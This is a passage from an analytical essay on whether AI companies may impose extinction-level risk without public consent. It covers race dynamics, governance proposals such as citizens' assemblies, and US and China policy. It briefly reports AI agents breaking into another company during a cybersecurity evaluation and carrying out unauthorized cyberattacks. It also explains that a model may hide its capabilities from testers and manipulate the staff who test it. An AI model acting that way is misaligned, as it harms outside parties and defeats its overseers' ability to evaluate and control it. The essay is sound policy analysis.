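The people of Bana, like the residents of the possible Swiss waste site, were asked because they lived closest to the source of the risk. Asking the nearest people works when the danger fades with distance, as it does with sterile mosquitoes. A working gene drive or a programme to cool the planet would affect people in many countries, and on the all-affected principle all of them would have a claim to take part in the decision. Local agreement would still be worth having, since nobody should have to host an experiment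 against their will, but it would be a mistake to treat the agreement of a few villages as Africa's consent.

The Saami, a group of 80,000 people, stopped a harmless balloon flight, which may seem to confirm Hansson's warning that a veto for everybody affected would block nearly everything. Stopping the flight did little harm, though, at least at first, because no patient was waiting for the results and the researchers could have consulted people and tried again. The case for letting a minority block a project is strongest when delay does little harm and the project can't be undone. It is weaker for malaria, where a ten-year delay would mean 140,000 more deaths in Burkina Faso at the present rate, some of which a successful gene drive might prevent.

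In both Sweden and Burkina Faso, people opposed a nearly harmless step because of what might follow it. This frustrates researchers, who need small trials to learn whether the later steps are safe. Opponents can answer that each completed stage brings in more money, careers and prestige, which makes a project harder to stop as it becomes more dangerous. Trinity gives this argument some support, because the work continued after the fear of a German bomb had gone. A reasonable compromise would be to treat permission for a trial as covering that trial only, and to name in advance who must agree before the first irreversible step.

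None of these precedents gives much support to the 90/10 project. The largest risk of global catastrophe that anyone in them reportedly accepted knowingly is Compton's three in a million, during a world war. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times as large.

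## The dispute over artificial intelligence

Some of the people who build advanced AI think the chance of it ending in disaster is far higher than the three in a million that Compton named. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, sees a greater than 10% chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had worked at OpenAI before that, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". If these estimates are right, the companies have in effect started the 90/10 project without a vote.

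### The charge

In his paper, which he finished in August 2025 just before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström compared the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, with the taxi driver at the bridge. He saw three differences. The passengers know that the risk is 1%, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model. GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but the risk is to eight billion lives rather than four. Finally, Altman has asked hardly anyone for their agreement, whereas the driver asks his passengers.

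Häggström thinks that all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. This isn't obvious for the unknown probability, which might be lower than 1%. He answers that developers must show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model, and he believes that none has done so. He puts the present risk at 10% or more. The absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5's release is as weak a guide to the odds as the outcome at Trinity.

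Häggström wants democratic consent, though not a veto for each individual, and his reasons go beyond the risk of extinction. Even if all goes well, he expects AI to severely disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and he thinks it unjust to do this to people who haven't agreed to it. The 90/10 example leaves out this problem because its good outcome benefits everyone by stipulation.

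The philosopher Émile Torres objects to the good outcome itself in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Truthdig, September 2026). Torres believes that Altman and Amodei hope for a future in which people upload their minds to computers. A rich elite would then become something other than human and leave everyone else behind, which Torres counts as a form of extinction. The two men's private hopes are hard to check, but a fair ballot would have to describe the good outcome as carefully as the bad one, since voters might disagree about whether it was good.

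Torres calls the race to build superintelligence a tyranny because the companies never asked the public for permission. Torres expects that the authorities would scramble to arrest the head of a fertiliser company in Toronto if he announced that a new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. A defender of AI could reply that fertiliser offers too little benefit for a fair comparison. But a doctor with a promising cancer drug also needs permission before she gives it to anybody, however many lives it might save.

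In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. Torres lists the eight people now on the company's board, among them a retired general and a former president of Sony, and calls the promise a lie. Altman may have meant it at the time and given it up later, but the public has elected nobody to the board. Torres also overstates Amodei's estimate by describing it as a 25% chance that AI might kill everyone. Amodei's estimate was for a future that went "really, really badly", which could also mean a war or a dictatorship that most people survived.

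Tristan Harris, a campaigner for humane technology, makes the charge in a podcast that Daily Maverick quotes: "basically six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". He says the leaders of the top laboratories believe there is an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance of extinction, and are willing to take that bet. This would mean 1.6 billion expected deaths, twice as many as in the 90/10 example. But Harris names nobody in the passage, and the leaders' public estimates vary. Torres reports that Elon Musk has given a figure of 20%, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says only that the risk is not zero and probably not negligible. Daily Maverick columnist Steven Boykey Sidley wants to put AI to a vote but admits that he has no idea what the question on the ballot would be.

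Others reject the charge because they don't believe in the danger. Franzen is less worried about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress and kill one another. Common Dreams reports that the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein sees no risk of superintelligence arriving. If she is right, the companies are not gambling with human survival. But a developer who believes the risk is 10% can't use this defence, any more than Steigleder's man with the pistol can excuse himself because it wasn't loaded.

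WPXI reports that AI models have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, and tests have already harmed outsiders who never agreed to them, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026.

### The developers' defence

Developers first cite the benefits AI could bring. Amodei promises that if Western companies build superintelligence in the right way, it will bring "a renaissance of liberal democracy and human rights". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that AI could soon "become the greatest contributor of progress across nearly every field". Developers can also fairly argue that stopping would lead to deaths. About 62 million people die each year, and if AI brought cures for a tenth of those deaths one year sooner, some 6 million people would live who would otherwise have died.

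Defenders of AI development also argue that stopping would achieve little because others would carry on. Altman said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Amodei writes that "we should arm democracies with AI" so that they can resist autocracies. An authoritarian government that obtained superintelligence first might use it to dominate the rest of the world, and nobody would have consented to that either.

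If someone is going to build superintelligence, people are better off if the first to build it takes the danger seriously. A careful company in the lead can study the most powerful systems, spend more on safety and press for rules that bind its competitors. If it dropped out, it would leave the field to people who worry less. This explains how someone can sincerely fear a disaster and still work on the technology that might cause it.

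Developers also deny that they want to decide alone. In a remark quoted by Truthdig, Altman accepts that they must "work within the democratic process", though it is slow and disorderly. In a statement published by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Chris Lehane wanted safety frameworks "developed through democratic institutions, informed by technical expertise and broad stakeholder input". On this view, voters elect governments, governments set limits, and companies may do as they like within those limits. This is a serious reply to Torres, since no country holds a referendum on each new medicine. But a regulator must approve a medicine before it goes on sale, so the reply depends on whether governments have set limits on AI that match the danger.

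### If someone else will build it

Häggström accepts that fear of rivals helps explain why companies press on, but denies that it excuses them. He compares the combination of this fear and commercial pressure to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did.

If a rival would otherwise build the same system at the same risk, a company can't use that as an excuse for building it, just as a thief can't justify taking a bicycle by saying that somebody else would have stolen it. The excuse also weakens the argument that the system's benefits justify the risk. The rival's system would produce the same cures, so a company that denies responsibility for the lives it endangers can't claim credit for the lives it saves. Someone who judges acts only by their results might conclude that the company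 does nothing wrong, but would also have to accept that its work brings no benefit.

Developers therefore need to argue that their taking part reduces the danger. Suppose that a careful company would build superintelligence with a 10% risk of extinction and a careless rival would build it with a 20% risk, and that only the first superintelligence built determines whether humanity survives. If the careful company competes, it has a 50% chance of finishing first.

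| Assumptions | Risk if the careful company stays out | Risk if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is certain to build, and racing adds no danger | 20% | 15% |
| The rival is certain to build, and racing adds 5 points to each company's risk | 20% | 20% |
| The rival has a 70% chance of building if left alone, and racing adds 5 points | 14% | 20% |

In the first row, the careful company makes everybody safer, including people who would have voted against it. This is like the project that cuts an existing 20% risk to 10%, which the builders might be justified in carrying out without a vote. In the last row, the company increases the danger, although its own system would still be safer than its rival's. The company's good intentions don't determine which row is accurate.

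Häggström summarises an account in which DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI's founders partly distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and later xAI distrusted OpenAI. The later three companies entered the race partly because they believed the technology would be safer in their own hands, but at most one of the four can be the most careful. Sharma and Monalisa observe in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that every competitor can regard itself as responsible while the race as a whole remains irresponsible.

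Rendall and colleagues make a similar case about countries. They see three dangers for the United States in a race with China: losing the race, provoking a war, or losing control of the AI. Only the first favours going faster, and a country that goes faster may still lose. Uncertainty about who was ahead could make either government quicker to attack in a crisis, and haste would encourage both to neglect safety. They add that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American effort to win could prompt China to start racing. Häggström also thinks Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world.

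These arguments don't show that a company would make anyone safer by stopping alone. Hélène Landemore, the political theorist whose work Cremer and Kemp draw on, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, accept that the race would continue without it. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), they argue that the race is more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, the hunters can catch the stag only if they all stay at their posts, and a hunter leaves to catch a hare only because he fears that the others will leave.

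Suppose a company values a shared slowdown at 10, racing at 6 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone at 0. It should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would do better to race even if it were certain its rival would slow down.

Whether the AI race is a stag hunt depends on what its leaders believe. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" implies that a lead is worth more than any shared slowdown. Someone who believes that will keep racing no matter how well inspectors can monitor the other side. But Landemore and Tang point out that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including whoever holds it.

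If a company may build a dangerous system only because its rivals would otherwise build a worse one, it must stop when they stop and help to make an agreement possible in the meantime. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace of development. Altman agreed within hours, and Musk posted that "Dario is right". After that, none of the three could honestly treat the others as certain to keep racing. Their remaining problem is how each can check that the others have slowed down.

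### What would have to happen first

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The ban would stay in place if either scientists or the public withheld their agreement. The 90/10 project would remain banned even if all 8 billion people voted for it, because scientists would not agree that a 10% chance of extinction is safe. The Statement does not specify who would certify the consensus, which public counts, or whether 60% is strong support.

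In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international slowdown. Landemore and Tang put the number of signatories at more than 1,300. The signatories probably had money and careers at stake, so their warning is better evidence of danger than a competitor's would be. But the letter leaves the decision to governments, and the employees had no authority to speak for the public.

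Amodei set out his own plan in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He promised to give independent evaluators lasting access to Anthropic's systems, similar to what employees have, and Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. Amodei also wanted "democratic coordination" on shared safety limits and "global coordination" between countries. The evaluators could report that a company was going too fast but could not stop it. This looks modest given Amodei's own warning, reported by Franzen, that AI might be able to take over the entire internet in six to twelve months.

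Landemore and Tang object that evaluators can't reassure a competitor or a foreign government if the companies hire them and set the limits they apply. They propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the laboratories and national governments, so that all sides could trust it as a witness.

An assembly of 1,000 people drawn at random from the whole world would include about 350 from China and India and 43 from the United States. Members could study the evidence for weeks, so their verdict would probably be better informed than the results of a poll. But each person would have a one in eight million chance of a seat, and those left out would not have given anyone their consent. The assembly would also depend on companies and governments to carry out its decisions.

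| Proposal | Who must agree | What happens without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Häggström's democratic consent | Well-informed electorates | Companies should not go ahead |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists and the public | The ban continues |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Governments, starting with the United States | The race continues |
| Amodei's essay | AI companies, then governments | Evaluators get access, but the race can continue |
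| Landemore and Tang's assembly | Citizens whom rival companies and countries trust | It depends on whether companies and governments have promised to obey |

None of these proposals gives a single person a veto, but they differ in what happens without agreement. Häggström and the Statement require agreement before anyone goes ahead, so a deadlock protects people who refuse the risk. The employees and Amodei require agreement before everyone slows down, so a deadlock favours the builders, and any large company or country can in practice block a slowdown by refusing to join it.

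A ban that can be lifted only by agreement could also last too long. If one camp of scientists never accepted that superintelligence was safe, people might die of diseases it could have cured, for decades after the danger had passed. The Statement's supporters can answer that it doesn't demand unanimity. They would still need to say how much disagreement should keep the ban in place, before anyone knows whether a given project would be allowed.

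### Who decides now

As of early December 2026, companies still make most of the decisions about how fast to build AI and when to release it. OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework, and Häggström describes the original 2023 version. Under that version, the company tested models in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act independently. It rated the danger in each area as low, medium, high or critical, and the worst rating determined what it allowed itself to do with the model. Amodei's and Hassabis's companies adopted similar schemes.

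Häggström thinks that these tests can't carry the weight that the companies put on them:

- No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet after its release, and users go on finding new abilities for months.
- A clever enough model may hide what it can do, so testers can trust the results only if they already know that it isn't deceiving them.
- Staff have to run a model in order to test it, which is itself dangerous if the model is good at manipulating people.

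Even with better tests, companies would still choose their own limits. Sharma and Monalisa ask why those limits should depend mainly on the judgement of firms that gain from moving first. Kent made the same complaint about the colliders. AI developers know their systems better than anyone else, but that doesn't qualify them to decide how much risk other people should accept.

A company can also change or neglect its own limits. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in one of its models. Later that month Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models crossed such thresholds. Bilge writes for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. OpenAI may have given the team's work to other staff, but outsiders had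 no say in the change.

The American government has so far preferred cooperation to compulsion. An executive order of June 2026 gives officials up to 30 days of access to certain advanced models before the developer releases them to other trusted partners, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. On 29 September the White House announced another order and an accord between Trump and the heads of six companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

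The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Its signatories, who include Altman, Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg, promised internal controls, teams to monitor their models, outside auditors and an independent committee to supervise the work, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026. Each will also aim to have a committee of its own board review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

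Auditors may catch dangers that a company's own staff missed, and a public deadline makes it embarrassing to do nothing. But the company hires the auditors, and the company's board judges whether it has kept its word. The accord gives the public no vote and no way to stop a project.

Several bills in Congress would go further, though none had become law by early December. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes three of them:

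- The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency could protect the public.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

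The FRONTIER Act would give an official outside the industry a veto. Its weak point is the word "imminent", because a company could argue that a 10% risk several years away doesn't qualify. The power to order a shutdown after an incident might contain a limited disaster, but it would be useless if the first serious incident killed everyone. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one Democrat is already rewriting the Act and may go ahead without its Republican author.

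The US congressional elections of November 2026 came closer than any earlier vote to what Häggström asked for. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Lau and colleagues think voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI. They may be right, but the exit poll combined AI with data centres, and people who voted against a data centre because of their electricity bills expressed no opinion about extinction. The elections were also limited to the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people.

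Even a clear mandate might not produce a law. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everybody takes part, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Londono (2026) welcomes this obstacle in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hoping it will lead to lighter rules that don't sacrifice innovation. The veto also lets a president who opposes restrictions block them almost alone, whereas no single person who fears extinction can block the companies.

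A national law would leave the rest of the world free to race. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries would also compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). His remarks left it unclear whether the warning channel was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

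When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi also calls for the two countries to keep AI under human control. These talks could build some of the trust that a stag hunt requires, and shared testing methods would help each side check on the other. But the commitments announced so far don't limit how powerful a system either country may build. The two governments rule about 22% of humanity, and the rest are not represented in the talks.
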